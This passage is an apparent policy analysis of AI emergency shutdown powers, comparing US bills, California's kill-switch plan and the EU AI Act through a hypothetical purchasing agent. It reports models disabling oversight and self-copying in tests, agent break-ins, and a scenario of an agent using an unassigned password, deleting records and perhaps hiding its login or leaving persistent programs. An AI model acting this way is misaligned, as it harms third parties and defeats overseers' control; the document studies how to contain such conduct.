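Supporters of narrow rules argue that the law should focus on the few companies that could cause a disaster. In a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, the sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act argued that tying the rules to heavy spending on AI research "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates" and leaves smaller firms free to build products. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, called the act a "targeted bill" with uniform standards.

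This argument is mainly about which companies to cover, and the July bill's emergency power applies a similar idea to orders. Suspending a whole model affects every customer who relies on it, so the July bill allows these orders only in cases of extreme danger, puts the burden of proof on the government and makes each order expire. The expiry dates are a safeguard that H.R. 9917 lacks.

A high threshold also limits political misuse. An official with a vague power to stop "unintended" behaviour could use it against a company that had annoyed the government, since every large model regularly does something unintended. If the law instead required a risk of 50 deaths, the official would find it much harder to invent a plausible case.

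The SAFE AI Act's sponsors accept part of this reasoning. They want far more regulation than the FRONTIER Act provides, but they too call the emergency power "targeted" and would reserve it for serious and immediate danger.

### The case for wide triggers

Those who want wider powers argue that a government which waits for a looming catastrophe will act too late. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Lieu's press release, pointed out that advanced models had tried in tests to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. These are early signs that something is wrong, and each would count under H.R. 9917 without anyone being hurt. (The examples came from controlled tests, though, and would themselves fall under the bill's exclusion.)

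Many also distrust the companies' own judgement. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) published a letter to the Senate signed with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others. The groups wrote that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents" with unreleased models, and asked for binding government standards.

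ARI objected that the July FRONTIER Act left developers to decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. The objection seems to overlook the emergency power, but it has some merit. If a model were likely to help criminals steal $300 million, the risk would fall below the threshold and the developer could release it.

Senator Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that lawmakers had left social media companies to regulate themselves and "cannot fail here". He thought the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company.

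Lieu's press release cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll is evidence of support for that requirement, but not for any particular rule about when the government may order a shutdown.

The bills differ both in how large an event must be and in whether it must already have happened, though the two sides often argue as if there were a single scale from narrow to wide. H.R. 9917 covers small events but only after they have happened, while the July FRONTIER Act covers future events but only enormous ones. Only H.R. 9917 would apply if an agent hid its actions from its developer and there was no prospect of mass harm. If a company were about to release a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, only the July FRONTIER Act would apply.

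The choice of trigger also depends on what the order does. A low threshold is easier to defend when the official can suspend one account for a day, because a mistake does little harm and the company can reverse it quickly. It is much harder to defend when the official can switch off a model that thousands of businesses use. H.R. 9917 combines a low threshold with the whole range of measures, and only the word "proportionate" limits the drastic ones to serious cases. A better bill might set a low threshold for suspending accounts and a high one for shutting down models.

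### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI: SAFE AI, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act. Their count did not include the AI Kill Switch Act, and there is no sign that a committee has voted on that bill.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

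The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Beyer asked for comments before they introduce the bill. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. No member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft.

In September, Senator John Kennedy announced a kill switch bill of his own, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators expected none of these proposals to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the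 House, committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both houses by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, which should help the bills' mostly Democratic sponsors, but a bill would still need the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

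Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its first weeks, most of its measures would start in the second half of 2028. Hashim and colleagues call that delay the bill's biggest problem. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, so for about a year and a half the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model before the evaluators and safety standards meant to identify dangerous models were in place.

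## California's plan for immediate shutdown orders, and the objections

While Congress worked on its bills, California drew up a plan that would let the state order an AI company to stop a dangerous system immediately, with court review afterwards. So far the plan consists only of recommendations.

### Executive Order N-9-26

The Governor of California, Gavin Newsom, signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026. The order instructs state agencies and creates no duties for AI companies. It gave the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's own administration, until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The agency had to consult national experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and to assess whether four ideas were feasible and likely to work:

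- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, to audit them periodically
- having such organisations check the safety documents that companies must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more cases of lost control, including those of 2026

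Two of these ideas had failed before. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. SB 53 originally required independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis.

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their tests. The industry's position had changed as well. Several of its leaders had just endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development.

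### What the state report proposes

The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised it: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Rob Reich, a professor at Stanford.

The agency recommends an emergency order that binds the company at once and stays in force while a court reviews it. The state could issue the order only if it had a credible reason to see an imminent threat and the company was unable or unwilling to deal with that threat.

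Suppose an agent running on the AI company's model gets into the control system of a Californian water utility, and the utility alerts the state at 9 am. If the company cuts the agent off at 9.20, the second condition isn't met and the state can't give an order, however serious the break-in was. If the company denies that the agent is its own, or its engineers try to stop the agent and fail, the state can act, even if nobody has drunk contaminated water yet. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would require an incident that has already occurred.

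Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the power as one for companies that refuse to act, but the proposal also covers companies that want to act and can't. An order alone would do little in that second case, so the agency also wants help from internet and power companies, which could presumably disconnect a data centre if the developer had lost control of its machines.

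The state could also give other corrective orders, which a company could contest before they took effect. For example, if a developer's shutdown procedure failed a routine test and nobody was in danger, the developer could first argue that the test was flawed. Waiting a few weeks would do little harm. The plan therefore needs a careful definition of an emergency, because an official who called an ordinary fault an emergency could act before hearing the developer's objections.

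Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, or within 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent, whereas SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases. SB 53 already has a 24-hour rule for any imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unless lawmakers keep that rule, a danger to one person would fall under the 48-hour limit. Faster reporting also helps only if someone reads the reports promptly. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email sat in an Australian government inbox for a day and a half. A report also doesn't by itself lead to an investigation, which GovAI considers essential for understanding why an AI system misbehaved.

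Besides emergency orders, the plan would have the state set baseline safety standards and independent organisations test models during training, development and use. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would limit a risky practice in advance, whereas an emergency order would stop a particular system that had become a threat. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

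### Why the agency rejects a single kill switch

Newsom had asked for a kill switch, and the press still uses the phrase, but the agency rejects the idea of a single switch. It wants each developer to have a containment plan for intervening at several levels, including individual agents and accounts.

A single shutdown switch for a whole model would often stop too much. Using it to stop one shop's faulty returns assistant would also stop every other product that runs on the model. People who know this may hesitate to use the switch, or use it too late.

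A shutdown order could also stop too little. In the Hugging Face break-in, turning off the model would have ended the agents' reasoning, but a program they had left on one of the company's servers could have kept running, and the stolen credentials would still have worked. Containing such an attack also means cancelling credentials, cutting network connections and warning the victim. If a copy of the model's weights has already left the developer, the developer can't switch that copy off.

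Developers would have to test their plans and have them certified. The certifiers would probably be the independent verification organisations that Newsom wanted to check the switch. California doesn't have any yet. His order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applying, so a certified plan is unlikely before the second half of that year.

The certificate will also be of little use if the certifier depends on the company's goodwill. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The agency therefore recommends that the state license the organisations and revoke the licences of any that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that officials consider assigning evaluators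 to companies, so that companies would no longer pick their own.

### Orders before a court has looked

American law usually requires the government to give people a hearing before it takes something from them. Under the agency's plan, a company could lose its main product for days before a judge looked at the evidence, and winning in court would not bring back customers who had left.

The evidence may also be poor. Before OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a Californian official might have had a credible reason to suspect the wrong developer, which would have been "unwilling" to stop an attack it had nothing to do with. An order could then have shut down an innocent company while the attack continued.

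Courts have nevertheless long allowed officials to act first in an emergency if a hearing follows promptly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors immediately halt a surface coal mine that endangered the public. The operator could apply for temporary relief, and officials had to respond within five days. Similarly, Cruise could appeal the California DMV's suspension of its robotaxis only after the suspension took effect.

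Critics could answer that a judge can also move quickly. California's courts can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes before hearing the other side, and the attorney general could ask for one. An independent person would then decide whether to issue the order, with a delay of some hours. But the state's lawyers would first have to gather sworn evidence about a technical event they might barely understand, and the judge would have to understand it too.

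The Supreme Court in *Hodel* also noted that the mining law described the dangers fairly specifically. "Credible reason" and "imminent threat" are looser, and a California law that left them undefined would be easier to challenge. The objection is therefore strongest against an open-ended order with vague grounds. A short order with clear grounds that lapses unless a court extends it would answer most of the objection. Orders under the federal AI Kill Switch Act would not lapse.

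### Political misuse

An official who can close a company immediately can also threaten to do so, and might never have to sign an order. A phone call mentioning one could be enough to make the company drop a lawsuit or change what its chatbot says about the governor.

Critics can point to June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that the federal government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. If the federal government could go that far under export law, a state law written for shutdowns might make such action even easier.

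Supporters can draw the opposite lesson from the same case. Governments will find some way to stop a model that frightens them, and a law that sets conditions in advance gives a court a standard for reviewing the decision. California's second condition gives a company a good defence, since the company can prevent an order by containing the problem itself and keeping a record.

One weakness of this defence is that whether a company "will not act" depends partly on what counts as enough. If the company suspends one account and the official thinks it should have suspended a whole model, the official could treat a sensible repair as a refusal. The certified containment plan could help if the law presumed that a company following its plan has acted.

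Critics could find some evidence of a political motive in how Newsom presented the plan. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release, accuses President Trump of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves, and commentators expect Newsom to run for president. But Newsom leaves office in January, so someone else would hold the power.

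### Free speech

Juan Londono warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. He argued that without clear rules, this power puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. The libertarian Cato Institute published the paper a month before the state report.

The worry applies easily to a shutdown order, because people use chatbots to write, research and read about politics, and the order would stop all of that along with the dangerous behaviour. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block expression before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. If judges applied the same test to AI models, an order that stayed in force through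 a long court case would probably fail.

The First Amendment objection has a good answer when the order responds to what an agent did. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop New York authorities from closing a bookshop where prostitution was taking place. The closure affected the sale of books, but the authorities' reason had nothing to do with the books. Similarly, an official who stops an agent for breaking into a water utility is not objecting to anything it wrote.

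New York's highest court then considered the closure of the same bookshop under the state constitution, and held that the authorities had to show it was no broader than necessary. California's constitution has its own free-speech clause, so a company there might try a similar argument. The state would find that argument hard to answer if it had turned off a whole chatbot when it could have stopped one agent.

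The free-speech claim is stronger when the danger lies in the words themselves, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, because the government would then be objecting to content. Even then, courts are unlikely to protect speech that helps people commit mass murder. The company would have a better case if the order also blocked everything else the model could say.

### Customers who depend on the model

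Small Wars Journal notes that the June export order in practice forced Anthropic to shut down two models for everyone, because the company could not check its users' nationality on a large scale. An order can therefore affect many more people than the official intended if the company cannot separate the targeted users from everyone else.

California's order could also affect other states. A hospital in Ohio might lose the software that schedules its operations because of a decision by an official whom Ohioans can't vote for. But a dangerous agent could also cause harm in other states, and an Ohio water utility under attack by one would benefit if California stopped it.

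The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article about the federal bill, takes the objection furthest by arguing that a kill switch would itself cause disaster. Realistically, hospitals, banks and electricity companies could all lose a model in the same minute, and a criminal who stole the means to trigger a shutdown could cause this deliberately.

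Companies can already turn off their own models, though, as OpenAI did in Italy the day after the Garante's order, so the risk of a sudden outage exists without a new law. The agency's plan adds a requirement to prepare and test narrower measures, which should make a total shutdown less likely. If those measures fail, however, customers would still lose service in a total shutdown. Customers who cannot tolerate an interruption would need a second model to switch to, whatever California decides.

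Supporters also have to compare the harm from a shutdown with the harm from leaving a dangerous model running. A shop that can't process returns for two days loses some business, but a town without safe water has a much bigger problem. The comparison is harder when the threat is uncertain and the outage is certain. This is a reason to start with the least disruptive measure that would work, which the levels of the containment plan make possible.

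### Nobody named to give the order

The state report does not specify which official would decide. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commercial blog post about the California and federal proposals, remarks that a law can authorise a shutdown in a sentence, but that it is harder to settle what evidence triggers the order, who may act on it and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) raised similar questions about kill-switch proposals in general a month earlier.

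The omission makes several of the other objections harder to answer. The governor could act quickly and would have to answer to voters, but is also the official companies would most suspect of political motives. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has the necessary lawyers, but his office is suing OpenAI, so an emergency order it issued against the company would look like a tactic in the lawsuit. The Government Operations Agency knows the plan best, but it normally handles matters such as state purchasing and has little experience with emergencies.

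The Office of Emergency Services is probably the best fit. It already receives the incident reports under SB 53, and its warning centre is staffed day and night. It would still need people who can tell a dangerous agent from a harmless malfunction at short notice.

Supporters can fairly reply that recommendations don't have to settle every detail, and that assigning powers to officials is the legislature's job. But a bill would have to specify which officials can issue orders, because a company that receives an immediate shutdown order has to be able to tell whether it is valid.

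The United Kingdom is at an earlier stage. The cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published the same day as California's plan, listed a "power to stop" among ten gaps in how the country deals with AI. The list also included controls on how companies use their models internally and safeguards before irreversible releases.

### The next governor and the legislature

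Xavier Becerra, who won the November election for governor, takes office in January 2027. He has promised to work with lawmakers early on a statute that provides "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", Lost Coast Outpost reports. That wording doesn't commit him to orders that take effect before court review. Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution to the debate on matters such as independent evaluation, but that does not amount to support for the emergency order.

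Lawmakers return to Sacramento on 7 December and can introduce bills from then on. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, but the legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. According to Kuang, Newsom had floated a special session in September, but he does not appear to have called one. A federal law could override whatever California passes, as the draft under negotiation in the US Senate would do.

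In the meantime, the legislature has to turn the recommendations into statutory text. It must name the official, define an imminent threat and decide which developers the power covers. It must also set a deadline for the court's review and decide what happens to an order if the court misses it.

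## Whether these powers can stop a single agent in time

A hypothetical case can test how the European and American rules would work against one agent on one night. It is set in March 2028, after the EU's duties for high-risk systems start, and assumes that Congress has passed the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and that California has enacted its agency's plan, both as they stood in late 2026.

### A purchasing agent at 2 am

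A furniture maker in Belgium uses an AI agent to find and order timber. An Irish software firm makes the agent and sells it to 400 companies. The agent runs on a model that a large Californian AI company hosts on its own servers.

At 02:00 on Tuesday 7 March, an instance of the agent starts looking for oak boards. A wholesaler has the right ones, but other customers have reserved them. The instance finds a password for the wholesaler's stock system in an old email. It logs in without permission, deletes the reservations and the customer records attached to them, and orders the boards. It finishes by 02:50, and the wholesaler loses €400,000.

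The news then travels as follows:

- 07:30: The wholesaler's staff find that the records are missing.
- 09:20: They trace the login to the furniture maker and phone its office.
- 09:30: The furniture maker switches the agent off.
- 11:00: The furniture maker tells the software firm.
- 14:00: The software firm tells the AI company.

These times are optimistic. OpenAI may have needed as long as 54 days to discover its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal.

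### Who has to report the deletion

Purchasing is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so neither the furniture maker nor the software firm has to report the deletion to an AI authority. If the agent were high-risk, the software firm would have until 22 March to report it, 15 days after learning of the damage. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that a company that makes both the agent and its model reports to the AI Office, not to a national authority.

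The AI company may have to report even though the software firm does not. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, and those that have signed the Code of Practice have five days to report a cyberattack. The AI company learned at 14:00 on 7 March that its model was involved, so its deadline would be 12 March. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy and its use of tools can determine whether it counts as one of these models. A provider whose model is good at running agents is therefore more likely to have this duty.

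The wholesaler itself has an earlier deadline. The deleted customer records contained personal data, and under the GDPR a company must normally report the loss of such data as a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours, here by 10 March. That authority may know nothing about the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which maps the legal duties of agent providers, lists eight EU laws or groups of laws that can apply alongside the AI Act, including the GDPR and two cybersecurity laws. Several offices could each receive a report on part of the incident.

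SB 53 requires no report, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. According to the text on the legal website Counsel Stack, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. H.R. 9917 might not qualify, because it has the same 15-day limit but no 24-hour rule for emergencies.

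Under H.R. 9917, the AI company would have until 22 March if the deletion is a "covered incident". The company could argue that it isn't, because the agent pursued its operator's intended goal of buying oak boards and only chose forbidden means. The Secretary of Homeland Security could reply that nobody intended the agent to clear other people's reservations. The Secretary's case would be much easier if the agent had also erased its login from the wholesaler's records to avoid detection, because hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism is a covered incident by itself.

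California's plan would shorten the deadline to 48 hours, moving it to 9 March. But it applies only to critical safety incidents, and nobody has yet written the wider definition that might include a case without injuries. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the plan would also protect contractors and former employees who report dangers. Somebody at the AI company might then tell the state before the company does.

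### Who could give an order, and to whom

A Belgian authority that heard about the deletion would have to find a breach of the AI Act before it could use Article 79. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting agents, says the article requires an order when an authority finds that a system presents a risk, but the text on the Future of Life Institute's page requires one when the authority finds that the system "does not comply". If the purchasing agent tells suppliers that it is a machine, there may be no breach.

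If the authority does find one, it could give an order the same day in an urgent case, but it would have to justify the urgency, which is hard once the instance has finished. In an ordinary case, the company has at least 10 working days to respond and then up to 15 to comply. Even if the evaluation took no time, the agent could lawfully keep running until 11 April.

An order to the furniture maker would stop all of its instances. An order to the software firm would reach all 400 customers, because Article 79 requires a company to correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU.

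If the software firm does not cooperate, the Belgian authority may also be able to turn to the AI company. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), an authority can in some circumstances ask other companies to restrict access to the interface through which customers reach an AI system. But unless the AI company can separate the furniture maker's requests from the rest, restricting access would affect all 400 customers.

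SB 53 gives no official the power to stop anything. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could order the AI company to suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" as soon as the Secretary determined that an incident had occurred. The account belongs to the software firm. The furniture maker might be a "user", which the bill does not define, but the AI company could single it out only if the software firm gave each customer its own identifier.

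Under California's plan, the state could act only if a threat were imminent and the company couldn't or wouldn't deal with it. After 02:50 there is probably no threat left, and by 09:30 the furniture maker has dealt with the agent.

Switching off an instance may not stop everything it started. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing agents, warns that an agent may have scheduled a future action, passed work to another agent or launched a program that runs without it. If the instance had set up a program to clear new reservations every night at 02:00, switching the agent off at 09:30 would not stop the next deletion. California could then give an order if the company failed to find and remove the program.

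### The four sets of rules compared

The table shows what the law would allow or require. Each report date is the last day the law allows, counted from 14:00 on 7 March, when the AI company learned of the deletion.

| Rules | Does the deletion qualify? | Latest lawful report | Earliest possible order | Who must obey | Narrowest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systems | Only if the agent also breaks the Act | None, as the agent is not high-risk | Same day, if urgent and the authority has found a breach | Furniture maker or software firm | All of the furniture maker's instances |
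| EU AI Act, rules on models | Probably, if the model is one of the most capable | 12 March under the Code of Practice; otherwise "without undue delay" | Same day in theory, if urgent | AI company | Some versions or functions of the model |
| SB 53 | No | None | No power to order a stop | Nobody | None |
| H.R. 9917 (bill) | Arguable | 22 March | As soon as the Secretary determines that an incident occurred | AI company | One account, user or use pattern |
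| California's plan | For a report, perhaps; for an order, only if a threat remains and the company can't or won't act | 9 March | At once, before a court reviews it | AI company | Possibly one agent, if the company's containment plan allows it |

None of the four guarantees an order that stops exactly one instance. H.R. 9917 and California's plan come closest, and neither is law.

In practice, the timing would probably differ from these legal limits. A company that wants to keep its customers may phone an authority long before the last lawful day, and the authority may act much later than the earliest day possible. The Garante took two days from its first letter to stop DeepSeek, and California's DMV took 22 days from the crash to suspend Cruise. At those speeds, an authority that heard of the deletion on 7 March would act between 9 and 29 March, but the instance had finished on 7 March,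 before anybody was awake.

### The cost of stopping every customer's agent

Timing is the simplest argument against using these powers on a single agent. The instance did all its damage in 50 minutes, but the shortest reporting deadline in the table is 48 hours. Even a one-hour deadline would make no difference, because the hour would start at 14:00.

An order that is too broad can be just as much of a problem. Suppose each of the 400 customers loses €500 a day without the agent. Turning it off for everyone then costs €200,000 a day, compared with €500 for the furniture maker alone. If another failure would also cost €400,000, a total stop saves money only if the agent would otherwise fail more than once every two days.

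How likely that is depends on the agent's record. If it had run unchanged for 100 nights with no other known failure, a reasonable guess is one failure every 100 nights. At that rate, the expected damage is €4,000 a day, and a total stop costs 50 times as much as it saves.

But the software firm may have moved the agent to a new version of the model on the evening of 6 March. If so, one failure on the first night suggests a rate of about one a night, or €400,000 a day, twice the cost of the total stop. A single night is very little evidence, and the true rate could be far lower or several times higher. Still, an official who can ask the software firm only one question should probably ask when it last changed the agent.

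The sum includes only financial losses from failures that somebody has noticed. If a criminal had learned how to trigger the behaviour, the last 100 nights would be a poor guide to the next one. The sum also gives everyone's losses equal weight, although the 400 customers chose to use the agent and benefit from it, while the wholesaler never agreed to take the risk. One could reasonably hold that customers should put up with some inconvenience to protect people like the wholesaler, even if the total cost is higher.

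### What one failure reveals about the other copies

The best argument for a product-wide order is that all instances run on the same model and code. If one instance used a password it found in an email, others may do the same. In the UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July test, telling the model that its target was a real person did not lower the rate of attacks, which suggests that such behaviour can come from the model rather than from one customer's instructions. The DMV took Cruise's whole driverless fleet off the road for a similar reason.

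The same software can behave very differently from one place to another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its own office. The first attempt lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost. A later version with better tools, including a second agent acting as CEO, did much better there. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

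Both sides can cite the experiment. The furniture maker's trouble may come from leaving passwords in emails, in which case customers who don't do this are in less danger. But a good record with 399 customers doesn't show that the agent is safe with the 400th, just as the good results in Anthropic's office did not predict the live fish.

A product order can also prevent the next case without switching anything off. The software firm could restrict the agent to passwords from an approved list, and all 400 customers would get the repair at once. Suspending only the furniture maker's agent would leave the fault in every other copy. An authority that had found a breach could therefore order the furniture maker to stop its agent immediately and give the software firm a few days to correct all the copies. This would cost €500 a day plus the price of the repair.

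European product law works well for ordering the software firm to take corrective action. Such an order would come too late to help the wholesaler but might protect the next one.

### How far the threat of an order makes companies act early

A power can also work without being used. When OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and Cruise halted its cars across the United States, both companies went further than the orders required. California's plan would also reward quick action, because a company could prevent an order by containing the problem itself.

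The furniture maker switched off the purchasing agent at 09:30 because an angry wholesaler was on the phone, and perhaps because it expected to have to pay for the damage. In the EU, the duty to suspend high-risk systems adds to this pressure, but it does not cover the purchasing agent.

The threat can also discourage a company from looking carefully for problems, because the reporting deadlines start only when it becomes aware of one. A deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor.

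Gardhouse and colleagues consider the AI Act weak on this point. They read Article 26 as requiring deployers of high-risk systems only to observe the system passively and suspend it when risks arise, not to implement the provider's oversight measures. This may be too pessimistic. The article, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and it mentions their freedom to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which assumes that they do implement them. But the article doesn't require deployers to have someone on watch at all hours.

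### What researchers say about agents under the AI Act

Few people argue that agents fall entirely outside the AI Act. The European Commission says that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient to cover them, although it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, reached a similar view in a 2025 report. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about that report, Staes-Polet explained that the Act imposes requirements on both the model and the agent built on it.

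The report also gives model providers a particular responsibility, because they have the most expertise and resources. In the invented case, the provider would be the AI company, which could cut off any request to its model within seconds but was the last to hear about the deletion.

The critics accept that the Act applies to agents but argue that it fits them badly. Gardhouse and colleagues, two of whom work at The Future Society, call the Act "artifact-centric", meaning that it regulates models and systems as separate objects whose risks people can identify in advance and assign to somebody. But an agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it can use and what permissions it has. The furniture maker's agent became dangerous because of an old email, which no test before the sale could have included.

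They also doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will work well for agents. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, which may not exist after an agent has done something irreversible. They argue that a kill switch needs somebody to specify the triggering events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent faces a new situation.

The point about kill switches is convincing for automatic ones, but a person who sees something odd can press a button without having foreseen it. Some automatic triggers are also easy to predict. For example, a company could decide beforehand that its agent should stop whenever it uses a password nobody assigned to it, and this rule would have saved the wholesaler's records.

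Reporting is also difficult because a provider has to establish a link between its system and the harm. With an agent, the harm may result from a combination of the model, the tools and the customer's settings, and each company sees only its own part. The wholesaler found the furniture maker in under two hours only because the login came from the furniture maker's network. The firms that supply the email service and the stock system have no role under the Act, because they are neither providers nor deployers of the agent.

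Gardhouse and colleagues write more about who would give the orders than about how quickly they could be given. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, 15 short of its target, and they worked on much more than enforcement. METR, a nonprofit that tests models almost exclusively for risks from agents, had 30. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn base pay of $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while METR offers research engineers $200,000 to $340,000. An authority that can't hire people who understand agents will be slow to act even if the law lets it act immediately.

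Researchers disagree about what the Code of Practice requires when several agents interact. Suppose the wholesaler had its own sales agent, which gave the purchasing agent the password in response to a polite request. Neither the request nor the reply would look harmful on its own. Gardhouse and Oueslati write in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code acknowledges this kind of risk but gives no guidance on how to reduce it or on whether model providers are responsible for it.

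*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Nugteren from the Canadian AI institute Mila, is more positive. It notes that the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that companies must evaluate, and that it requires safety measures, including techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents. Gardhouse and colleagues reply in effect that the Code only lists such techniques as options and lets each provider pick those it finds suitable. If they are right, a company could comply without adopting any of these techniques.

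Gardhouse and colleagues point to California and New York as an alternative. The strictest duties there depend on the developer's size, not the system's purpose, so nobody has to decide whether buying timber is a high-risk use. But these laws do not cover smaller companies, so the Irish software firm would have no duties under them. The researchers would like regulators to pay more attention to the tools and permissions agents receive, and to use existing law such as contract, liability and financial regulation.

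### A contact who answers at night

A faster power would need someone to receive the order. Suppose the wholesaler's security software flags the strange login at 02:15 and wakes an employee, who phones the AI company's emergency desk at 02:25. If the desk can find the right instance within 10 minutes, the instance stops at 02:35, 15 minutes before it would have finished.

This version involves no official, because an authority between the wholesaler and the AI company would add at least one more phone call, and somebody there would have to judge whether the wholesaler was telling the truth. The law could do more by requiring companies to run the desk and reserving government orders for cases where the desk refuses or nobody answers. H.R. 9917 would require the AI company to be able to suspend an account, but would not require it to answer calls asking for a suspension.

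Not every company can afford to staff a desk around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four or five full-time employees. That expense would be minor for the AI company but significant for a software firm with 20 employees. This is another reason to give the duty to the model provider, in line with Staes-Polet's point about resources.

The desk would also attract criminals. Someone wanting to harm the furniture maker could phone at night, pretend to be an official and have its agent turned off. The desk would need a way to check who is calling, such as a code agreed with each authority in advance. A mistake would do less harm if the desk could suspend only one account for a few hours.

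### A way to identify the instance

Someone has to work out which of the software firm's instances was responsible from the username, time and network address in the wholesaler's records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) suggests that an incident report could include an agent ID, if one is available. With an ID on the login, the desk could find the instance in its own records without calling the furniture maker first.

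The ID must not depend on the agent's cooperation, because an instance that logs in with somebody else's password looks like that person and might not add its own ID to the request. The software firm would have to attach the ID automatically to all traffic leaving its servers, at a point the agent can't change. The websites receiving that traffic would also have to record the ID, which they now have little reason to do.

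*Safe AI Evaluation* observes that incomplete records of an agent's tasks make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. If the software firm can't tell which instance placed the oak order, it has to stop all of the furniture maker's instances, or in the worst case every customer's.

### An order limited to an account

H.R. 9917 shows that a legislature can write an account-level power in a few words. European authorities might get the same result by ordering the software firm to "restrict" the supply of the agent to one customer, but Article 79 does not mention accounts, and such an order would still require a breach. A clearer power would let an authority briefly suspend one customer's access, even without a breach, if there was good evidence of ongoing harm.

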